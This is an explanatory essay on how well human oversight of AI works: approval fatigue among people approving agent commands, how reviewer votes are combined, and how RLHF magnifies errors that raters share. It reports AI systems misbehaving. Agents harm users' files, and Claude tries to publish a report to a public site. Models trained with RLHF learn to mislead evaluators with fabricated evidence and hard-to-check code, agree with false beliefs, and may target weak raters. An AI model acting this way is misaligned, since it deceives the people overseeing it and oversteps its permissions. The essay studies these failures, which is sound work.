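The mammogram readers were specialists with an obvious reason to care. The 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's August 2026 study had a task closer to AI oversight and did much worse, with 86.4% approving the one dangerous command in their session. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

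Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The automatic check blocked it 89% of the time, regardless of session length.

The drop from 17% to 5% may well be a vigilance decrement, but each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at random. Testers who clicked through prompts without reading may have answered more of them, in which case the late group would include more people who were careless from the start.

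Even testers who had seen few prompts approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue over the session can account for only a small part of the failure. Perhaps they didn't read the prompt, didn't recognise the danger, or didn't care because none of their own code was at risk. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it has no equivalent of the special session for mammograms. Showing the same testers a batch of commands, half of them dangerous, and asking them to pick out the dangerous ones would have shown how skilled they were to begin with.

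The false approval rate of 86.4% also makes it hard to call individual testers weak links in the strict sense, since nearly all of them approved the command. Each tester saw only one command, so the result can't show whether a minority is consistently more careful. Psychologists can detect such differences by measuring people over many trials. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that differences between people predict who finds rare targets. Nobody has published a similar result for people who approve an agent's commands.

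Anthropic had a product to justify, and independent researchers might find a smaller gap if they tested developers protecting their own code. But their results would have to differ greatly from Anthropic's to reverse the finding. In the direct comparison, the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed.

Requiring both the check and a tester to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 143 commands, but the check also blocked 137 of those. Of the 116 commands that the check let through, testers caught only 6, or 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, so the commands that got past the check apparently tended to get past people too.

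### Approval fatigue in everyday use

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) treat approval fatigue as part of a wider problem, in which overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They also warn that poor oversight can feed back into training and reinforce itself.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people who approve commands with little scrutiny can still be demanding about other things. Users see plans less often than commands, before the work begins, and in language they can argue with. The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design, whereas there is seldom any reason to refuse a command that lists files. Anthropic didn't insert dangerous plans into users' sessions, so it's unknown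 how many of those users would catch one.

Many users avoid some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. When a prompt is skipped, no rater reviews the action, which is a more extreme failure than inattention. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) shows that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some of them had switched to another kind of supervision rather than simply becoming more careless.

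*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, evidently including a few of the same cases, the prompt didn't contain enough information for anyone to judge the request. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Even a fully alert expert could approve that and cause a disaster, so not every false approval is due to inattention or lack of skill.

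Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This supports the experiment less strongly than it seems to, because an AI model did the grading and users choose their own mode. People who do riskier work may prefer to approve each step themselves.

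### When a person is still the right safeguard

On the evidence so far, asking a person to approve every command is a poor safeguard, and adding more prompts can make it worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight but leads to a worse outcome, because each request uses some of the reviewer's limited attention.

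Sending people fewer requests should also make the dangerous ones less rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. A person who reviews them all sees one dangerous command in every hundred. If an automatic check passes on only the commands it flags as suspicious, say 9 dangerous ones and 20 safe ones, almost a third of what the person sees is dangerous. The mammogram study gives reason to expect better judgment under those conditions. But the person never sees the tenth dangerous command, so this arrangement can't catch any dangerous command that the check misses.

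The automatic check also misses some attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. No one tested human reviewers on the same attacks, so this doesn't show that people would do better.

People have a clearer advantage when the right answer depends on something only they know. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this and asked the user what to do next. Software can detect that a site is public, but the report's owner is much better placed to judge whether its contents are secret. People have a similar advantage when choosing between two designs, or when deciding on a change to a live system if they will be responsible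 for the result.

Even then, the person needs enough context to decide. Mitchell and colleagues cite an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. A user whom the agent consults once in three hours is rested, but may no longer know what the agent has been doing. The prompt would have to show an action's likely effects, but most prompts now show only the command. Breaks, rotation and planted test items may also help keep reviewers alert.

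### Could working conditions tilt many raters at once?

Tired reviewers mostly fail by letting problems through. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain might also change what raters prefer. They define a *rater state shift* as a lasting change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control caused by working conditions. If the shift affects the rater's preference labels, those labels reflect the rater's condition as well as the quality of the answers. Raters who work for the same vendor on the same distressing material might shift in the same direction, which the paper calls *correlated rater state bias*.

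A simple formula shows why a large number of labels wouldn't remove such a tilt:

share of labels for answer A = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the share A would get from raters in their normal state, f is the fraction of labels given under strain, and δ is how far strain moves the preference towards A. If 20% of labels come from strained raters and strain adds 15 percentage points, A gains 3 points. Two equally good answers would then split 53 to 47 in A's favour, and collecting more labels would not correct this.

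When raters in a group resemble one another, a large pool also contains less information than it seems to. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for this:

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of raters, n the size of each group that shares conditions, and ρ the correlation within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of raters is about 48. The correlation doesn't change the average tilt, but it makes estimates of it much less precise. Raters who drift together also keep agreeing with one another, so comparing them won't reveal any of them as a weak link.

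These values are all illustrative, and the hypothesis is untested. Researchers have never measured the correlation among RLHF raters. There is good evidence of psychological strain among people who moderate violent and abusive content. There is little evidence of it among people who compare chatbot answers, and none that strain has changed their labels. The paper predicts that strained raters will increasingly favour replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, especially when the user is in distress. Finding chatbots that answer this way wouldn't confirm the prediction, because companies may have made them warm on purpose.

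A better test would follow individual raters over time and check whether their preferences drift as they see more distressing material. It would have to control for changes in topic, instructions and the model under review. If the labels still stayed stable, the hypothesis would be much less plausible. AI developers and their vendors hold most of the necessary records, which would have to show who made each label and when.

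## When one weak rater is enough: the rule for combining judgments

Raters who approve far more bad outputs than others weaken oversight only if their mistakes affect the final verdict. Whether they do depends largely on how an organisation combines judgments. The same weak rater can let most flaws through under one rule and hardly any under another.

### Averages, weakest links and best shots

Economists had usually assumed that individual contributions to a jointly supplied good add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other cases. In a *weakest-link* system, only the smallest contribution counts, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. In a *best-shot* system, only the largest counts, as when many people try for a single prize and one success is enough for everyone.

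In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied the idea to computer systems and illustrated it with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on the combined effort of its builders, or only on its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest matters. When effort is harder for some people than for others, adding people makes the system more reliable if efforts add up, but less reliable if the result depends on the weakest link, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very hard.

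If a company sends each output to one reviewer at random, it gets the average performance of the pool. If several reviewers see an output and one approval is enough, a flaw only has to get past the most lenient of them, so the outcome depends on the weakest link. If one objection is enough to block the output, only one reviewer has to notice the flaw, which makes the system best-shot. Majority voting falls between the one-approval and one-objection rules.

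Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, put these rules into one formula. A committee of n members accepts a project if at least k of them approve it:

P(accepted) = Σ from j = k to n of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here p is the chance that any one member approves, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. For a bad output, p is the false approval rate. If k = n, every member has a veto, and if k = 1, one approval is enough. The formula assumes that all members are equally good and that their errors are independent, so a pool with one weak member needs a slightly longer calculation.

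### Ten reviewers and one kind of flaw

Suppose a company has ten reviewers and is worried about one kind of flaw, such as commands that delete data without a backup. Nine catch 90% of these flaws and the tenth catches 20%, so their false approval rates are 10% and 80%.

If each output goes to one reviewer at random, the share of flaws that pass is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 80% = 17%. The weak reviewer handles a tenth of the outputs but passes almost half of the flaws that get through (8 of the 17 points).

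If all the work can be steered to the tenth reviewer, 80% of the flaws pass, and the skill of the other nine makes no difference. Milder steering can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose outputs wait in a shared queue and the weak reviewer works three times as fast as each of the others. That reviewer then handles a quarter of the outputs, and 27.5% of the flaws pass.

Now suppose three reviewers, chosen at random, see each output. The weak reviewer sits on 30% of these panels.

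| Rule | Flaws passed by three careful reviewers | Flaws passed by two careful reviewers and the weak one | Flaws passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objection blocks the output | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| The majority decides | 2.8% | 15.4% | 6.6% |
| One approval is enough | 27.1% | 83.8% | 44% |

In this example, a careful reviewer misses 10% of flaws, a weak one misses 80%, and they err independently. When any of the three reviewers can veto, a flaw passes only if all three miss it. The chance is 0.1³ = 0.1% for a careful panel and 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.8% for a panel with one weak reviewer. When one approval is enough, a flaw passes unless all three catch it, so the chance is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% for the careful panel and 1 − 0.2 × 0.9² ≈ 84% for the panel with the weak reviewer.

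Under majority rule, a panel misses the flaw only if at least two reviewers miss it. In a careful panel, the chance of this is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. In a panel with one weak reviewer, either the weak reviewer and at least one colleague miss it (0.8 × 0.19 = 15.2%), or the weak reviewer catches it and both colleagues miss it (0.2 × 0.01 = 0.2%), for a total of 15.4%. The last column weights the two kinds of panel by 70% and 30%.

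A careful reviewer working alone would let through 10% of the flaws. Adding a careful colleague and the weak reviewer, and deciding by majority, would raise that to 15.4%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains when a larger group can do worse. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority decisions become more reliable as a group grows, provided that its members are equally competent, are each right more often than not, and err independently. If newcomers are much less competent than existing members, adding them can make the majority less reliable.

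Few organisations would deliberately accept work on one approval out of three, but the rule can arise by accident if submitters may take rejected work to another reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz call such an organisation a *polyarchy*, in which a project moves from one unit to the next until one approves it or all have rejected it. If a flawed output can be submitted to all ten reviewers in turn, it is stopped only when all ten catch it, so it passes with a chance of 1 − 0.9⁹ × 0.2, or 92%. With only the nine careful reviewers, the chance is still 61%. Removing the weak reviewer therefore helps much less here than making a rejection final, or at least showing the rejection to the next reviewer.

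### Flaws that everyone misses

All these figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) applies the same calculation to inspectors who each catch 70% of faults. Together, two should catch 91% and three should catch 97.3%, but Cymek warns that people who check the same thing are rarely independent in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists influences that make people err together even when they vote in secret, including shared misleading evidence, shared concepts and methods, and conditions such as noise or heat.

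Suppose all ten reviewers miss the same 5% of flaws, perhaps because none of them knows the relevant part of the software, but each person's overall catch rate stays the same. Of the remaining flaws, each careful reviewer then misses 5 in 95, and the weak one misses 75 in 95.

The 5% of bad outputs that every reviewer misses pass under every rule. When each of three reviewers has a veto, the total share of bad outputs that pass rises from 0.3% to 5.1%, and even a hundred reviewers with vetoes could not bring it below 5%. Under majority rule, the share rises less, from 6.6% to 7.9%. When one approval is enough, it falls from 44% to 38%, because reviewers who miss the same flaws give a bad output fewer separate chances to pass. With a single reviewer chosen at random, it stays at 17%.

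Dutch breast cancer screening uses a veto rule, and its results suggest that such overlap can be large. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed 99,013 mammograms in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*. Two radiologists read each one without seeing the other's verdict, and either could recall the woman for more tests. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers added 82. Another 162 cancers came to light between screening rounds.

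On these numbers, the first readers found 72% of the 860 cancers. If the second readers had been equally good and their errors independent, they should have found about 175 of the remaining 244, more than twice as many as they did. This comparison is rough, because some of the 162 cancers found later may not have been visible on the mammogram. But the readers' errors would look independent only if all but about 13 of those 162 had been invisible.

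### The price of a veto

The second readers also raised the number of healthy women called back from 2,312 to 2,842. That is 530 more false alarms for 82 more cancers detected, or about six and a half per cancer. Coolen and colleagues consider this acceptable, though they note that some small, slow-growing cancers might never have harmed the patient.

Vetoes can waste far more good work when flaws are rare. Suppose each of the ten reviewers wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs. If any member of a three-person panel can veto an output, the panel blocks 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, of the good work, while a majority vote blocks only 0.7%. If 10 outputs in 1,000 are flawed, the two rules compare as follows.

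| Rule for three reviewers | Flawed outputs that pass, of 10 | Good outputs blocked, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| The majority decides | 0.66 | 7 |
| One objection blocks the output | 0.03 | 141 |

Moving from majority rule to vetoes therefore blocks more than 200 additional good outputs for every additional flaw it stops. That may be worth it if the flaw would wipe out a customer's database, but not if it is a clumsy sentence. Sah and Stiglitz derive the general pattern that a committee should require more approvals when the projects on offer are worse, either because more of them are bad or because the bad ones do more damage. Majority rule is best in the special case where members make both kinds of error equally often and projects accepted without screening would break even on average.

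A veto also creates the opposite kind of weak link, since one overcautious reviewer can block good work. If the tenth reviewer rejected half of all good outputs instead of 5%, panels that included that reviewer would block 55% of good outputs. Reviewers who learn that a colleague objects to everything may start to ignore the objections, which would remove the protection the veto was meant to give.

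The benefit also depends on who holds the veto. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, another study of double reading, based on eight radiologists, two breast specialists made 25 of the 37 detections that came only from the second reader. The pairs discussed their disagreements instead of acting on every objection, and in one case they dismissed a cancer that the first reader had spotted.

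Economic theory also suggests that a reviewer who knows that two colleagues hold a veto too might look less carefully. Hirshleifer found that people undersupply a shared good most severely in best-shot systems, since anyone who expects somebody else to succeed can save the effort. Cymek tested for this in two laboratory experiments with simulated mammograms, each with about 20 people working alone and 40 working in pairs. When the second inspector couldn't see the first's marks, neither slacked, and pairs found more targets than individuals but also raised more false alarms. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they searched for less time than the first, though pairs still found more targets than individuals. Earlier studies of people monitoring an autopilot together had found no advantage for pairs. Even without shared errors, the 0.3% in the example is optimistic because it assumes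 that people look just as hard when others are checking too.

### Pooled preference labels

Developers fit a reward model to all the preference labels together, with no panel or veto, so training is closer to an average than to a weakest-link system.

Suppose raters compare an accurate answer with a flattering one. Weak raters prefer the flattering answer 90% of the time, and careful raters prefer it 30% of the time. If weak raters supply a share w of the labels, then

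share of labels for the flattering answer = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w

The flattering answer gets more than 50% of the labels only if w is more than one third. If one label in ten comes from a weak rater, it gets 36%, and the Bradley–Terry formula puts its reward about 0.58 below that of the accurate answer, compared with 0.85 below when all the raters are careful.

The threshold applies to the share of labels that weak raters supply, not their share of the pool. If they work twice as fast as careful raters, they supply a third of the labels once they make up a fifth of the pool. The threshold also depends on weak raters leaning the same way, since random clicking alone could never make flattery win. If careful raters leaned towards flattery too, it would win without any weak raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this kind of shared error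 from labels into the learned reward.

Averaging protects against a weak minority only while the model treats all raters alike. Suppose again that one rater in ten is weak, and that each comparison is between an accurate answer and a flattering one. A model that always gives the accurate answer wins 64% of the comparisons, and one that always flatters wins 36%. A model that flatters only the weak raters wins 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%. This is *targeting*, or behaving differently toward weak raters based on some cue. Its advantage over constant accuracy is 0.8w, where w is the share of weak raters, so it gains something whenever there are any. But with one weak rater in a hundred, the gain is only 0.8 percentage points, and noise or the penalty for drifting from the starting model could easily outweigh it.

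The reward model also needs a cue, because it normally sees the conversation but not the rater's name. If the person who wrote the conversation also rated it, as chatbot users do, their wording or choice of subject may give some indication of who the rater is. The one-third threshold then applies separately to each kind of conversation the model can recognise. To push the weak share past a third, a cue has to be more than 4.5 times as common in weak raters' conversations as in careful raters' if one rater in ten is weak, and about 50 times as common if one in a hundred is. If strangers rate the conversation, clues about its writer reveal little about the rater. Whether models find usable cues in practice is an empirical question.

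### Hidden context and the Borda count

The rater's identity is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call *hidden context*: anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Other examples are the rater's momentary lapses and the instructions they were following. The researchers proved that standard reward-model training combines labels across hidden contexts according to the *Borda count*, a voting rule. In this setting, an answer's Borda count is

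average, over the other answers, of P(a rater prefers this answer to that one)

and the reward model ranks answers in the order of their counts. With only two answers, the one that most labels favour comes first, so the one-third threshold holds. With more answers, the threshold can move.

Suppose weak raters supply 30% of the labels, and the flattering answer narrowly loses to the accurate one, 48% to 52%. Developers also compare both with a third, blunt answer, which the flattering answer beats 90% of the time and the accurate answer beats 80%. The flattering answer's average win rate is then 69% and the accurate answer's is 66%, so the reward model ranks flattery first even though it loses the direct comparison. In this example, weak raters need to supply only a quarter of the labels for flattery to rank first.

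The Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head, a known defect that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that weighting the comparisons suitably can fix this by making the reward model respect head-to-head majorities. That would restore the one-third threshold in the example, but it wouldn't help once most labels favour flattery.

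The Borda count also gives little weight to how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their labels train the chatbot to mention it less, which saves the majority a little time but may leave some poorer students unable to afford college. Similarly, a careful rater who spots a dangerous error contributes one label, the same as a weak rater who mildly enjoyed the compliments.

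The researchers also tested mixing labels on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Raters had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, but the reward model's training data didn't indicate which standard applied. The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. These raters were following different instructions and weren't necessarily weak, but the experiment shows that one group's labels can make a reward model more likely to prefer answers that another group would reject.

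Developers may not notice such a mixture. If 36% of labels favour flattery, the pool may contain one weak rater in ten, or everyone may favour flattery 36% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that researchers can't identify hidden types of rater from comparisons of two answers, and need rankings of three or more. Records of who gave each label should also help, since they show whether the same people keep choosing flattery.

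Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests hidden context. Developers can then judge each answer by the bottom of its range, which works somewhat like a veto, because an answer that one group strongly dislikes scores badly even if others love it. One version of this method cut the rate in the jailbreak test from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. But the method doesn't identify which group is right, so although it would mark down a flattering answer that careful raters dislike, it could also mark down an accurate one that weak raters dislike.

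The Borda theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* relays an objection by Dai and Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless related answers and changes as developers collect more labels. A real reward model also applies what it learns from one answer to similar ones, so a preference for flattery that prevails in one subject may spread to others where careful raters are in the majority.

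## Errors that most raters share, and how training magnifies them

The rule for combining raters' judgments determines which mistakes reach the reward model. Training can then turn a slight bias among raters into something the model does almost every time. So the argument about weak links needs three premises: raters differ, their mistakes can affect the verdict, and training moves a model toward whatever raters wrongly reward.

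A model can come to exploit rater errors without intending to, because the learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more common whether they are right or only look right. This can happen even without weak links. If most of the pool makes the same mistake on the same outputs (a *shared error*), the reward model learns that mistake too, because there is no careful majority to outvote the raters who make it.

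### How a slight lean grows

Shapira and colleagues worked out how far training shifts a given behaviour. Developers maximise the average reward minus τ times the divergence from the starting model, and that problem has an exact solution:

new share of an answer = old share × e^(r/τ) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, and Z is the average of e^(r/τ) over the starting model's answers, which makes the new shares add up to 100%. A smaller τ means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimisation. It follows that

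change in a behaviour = Cov(behaviour, e^(r/τ)) / Z

The behaviour can be anything we can score in each answer, such as 1 for endorsing a user's false belief and 0 for correcting it. Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers, and it is positive if answers that show the behaviour tend to have higher values of e^(r/τ).

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model has only two answers, agreeing 20% of the time and correcting the user 80% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry formula makes its reward higher than the correction's by ln(60/40), or about 0.405. If the correction has reward 0 and τ is 1, e^(r/τ) is 1.5 for agreement and 1 for correction. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.08, and Z is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. Agreement therefore rises by 0.08/1.1, or 7.3 percentage points, to about 27%,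 and it rises much further when the penalty is weaker (a smaller τ).

| Penalty τ | Value of e^(r/τ) for the agreeing answer | Share of agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 94% |

If raters had preferred the correction 60% of the time, training with τ = 0.1 would have cut agreement from 20% to 0.4%. Optimisation magnifies the raters' preference in either direction, so the result depends heavily on whether they prefer the correction more or less than half the time. Practical training methods only approximate the exact solution, but they should usually move agreement in the same direction.

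When the penalty is strong, a simpler formula is nearly right:

change ≈ (1/τ) × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the share of agreeing answers at the start. Under weak optimisation, then, it's enough to compare the two average rewards. The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident of the facts is practically immune. That is too reassuring if optimisation is strong. In the example with τ = 0.1, a model that starts by agreeing 0.1% of the time ends up agreeing 5.5% of the time.

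Strong optimisation also makes rare, high-scoring answers matter more than the average. Suppose all corrections have reward 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers have reward 0 and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, has reward 2. Agreeing answers have a much lower average reward (0.2 against 1), and training with τ = 1 makes them less common. With stronger optimisation, at τ = 0.25, the average of e^(r/τ) is about 299 for agreeing answers and 55 for corrections, so training makes agreement more common, almost entirely because of the persuasive tenth.

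### When raters' bias becomes the reward model's

The rewards come from preference labels, so Shapira and colleagues also asked how biased raters have to be before agreement earns more than correction. They consider all pairs that consist of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and define

bias = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer in a given pair. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when this bias is positive. If the choices fit only roughly, the result still holds as long as the bias is large compared with the misfit.

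With one answer of each kind, the condition is that most labels favour agreement, as in the one-third threshold for weak raters. With more answers, a majority isn't always enough. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but the bias is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09. Very weak optimisation would therefore make agreement slightly rarer. At τ = 1, agreement would already become more common, because training can drop the absurd answers and keep the others.

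Raters with this bias may reward an answer for agreeing with the user, whether the user thinks a tax is too high or too low. A dataset that balances the two opinions can therefore still train a reward model to score agreement highly.

Raters may do this out of kindness to the user, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels from prompt writers produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters, but they haven't tested this.

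They did test how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with a false belief. They took questions with known answers from three public datasets and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong guess or the objection "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored all 128 with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Three reward models of very different sizes gave similar results.

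The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest, a method called *best-of-N*. Picking from more answers made agreement with the user's error more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts. The model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

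Reward models still scored the correction higher on most prompts, so they hadn't simply learned to reward agreement. The 30–40% figure may be too high or too low, because the researchers told the language model to be supportive in one set of answers and accurate in the other. The reward models may have responded to an encouraging tone or to length, which the researchers didn't control for.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, a penalty subtracted from the reward for answers that endorse a false belief. In the two-answer example, a penalty of 0.405 exactly cancels the raters' lean. To apply it, though, the developer needs to know which of the user's beliefs are false and which answers endorse them, and more labels from the same raters wouldn't supply that information.

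### Careful evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the main human experiment on this premise. They trained small language models, without telling them to mislead anyone, on two tasks where the researchers knew whether each output was correct. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems, and the researchers checked each program with an average of 34 tests per problem.

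For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

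They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the arguments, and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per argument or ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and never judged the same question twice.

| Task and source of reward | False approval rate, before and after RLHF | All wrong verdicts, before and after | Rise in approval |
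|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. The researchers calculated the false approval rates only on questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the later model wasn't failing on harder questions. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

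Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' explanations to see what RLHF had changed. Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and their evidence was more convincing even when the model had made it up. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluator wrote.

The evaluators were no lazier after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on arguments from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). The researchers also trained models with a reward for actual correctness and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less. The flawed reward therefore explains the rise in false approvals better than anything else about RLHF.

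Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. With more time, they would presumably have caught more errors. But the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the false approval rate still rose by 24 points. Giving raters more time therefore doesn't guarantee a reward that is safe to optimise.

Such a rise can make a majority vote less reliable than a single evaluator. Suppose three evaluators judge each wrong answer independently, each with the average false approval rate from the first row. Before RLHF, a majority approves 37% of wrong answers, compared with 41% for one evaluator. After RLHF, the majority approves 72%, compared with 65% for one evaluator. If each evaluator has a veto, the share of wrong answers that pass rises from 7% to 28%. These veto figures are too low if the evaluators share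 errors.

### Differences between the evaluators

The effect was widespread rather than confined to a few gullible evaluators. Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two versions and found that it rose after RLHF for 71% of evaluators with the first reward, 76% with the second and 90% with the third. If RLHF had made no difference, it should have risen for about half. The average rise was unlikely to be due to chance, although the evidence for the ten programmers was only just strong enough to support this.

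The researchers had also removed many likely weak links before they began. For question answering, they hired 45 people and kept 35 after a practice round of ten arguments. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who blindly agreed with the model. For programming, they hired 20 and kept 10, dropping people who were careless or who seemed to be submitting a chatbot's work. The main results therefore come from people who had been screened for skill and care.

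This is strong evidence for shared errors, but the study covers only two tasks, and its models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. A newer model might argue for wrong answers more persuasively, but it would also get more of these questions right.

Later work is consistent with this result, though it doesn't repeat the experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF on four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. All four kinds became more common in Marketplace, one of the paper's tests.

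*RLHS* (2025) attributes part of the problem to timing, since raters usually judge an answer before anyone knows how well it worked. It proposes collecting ratings after a simulation of what happens next. Models trained this way scored higher on true usefulness than models trained on immediate ratings. If this result carries over to real use, even an attentive, skilled rater can reward the wrong answer, because the evidence against it comes later.

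### Agreement in preference data

Sycophancy is the best-studied candidate for a shared error. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five chat assistants they tested. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

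To find out whether raters encourage this, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. An AI model compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used the results to predict the rater's choice. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature changed the chance that a rater would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

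Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive, sycophantic answers that agreed with them. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored these answers above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's error above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, five for each pair, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

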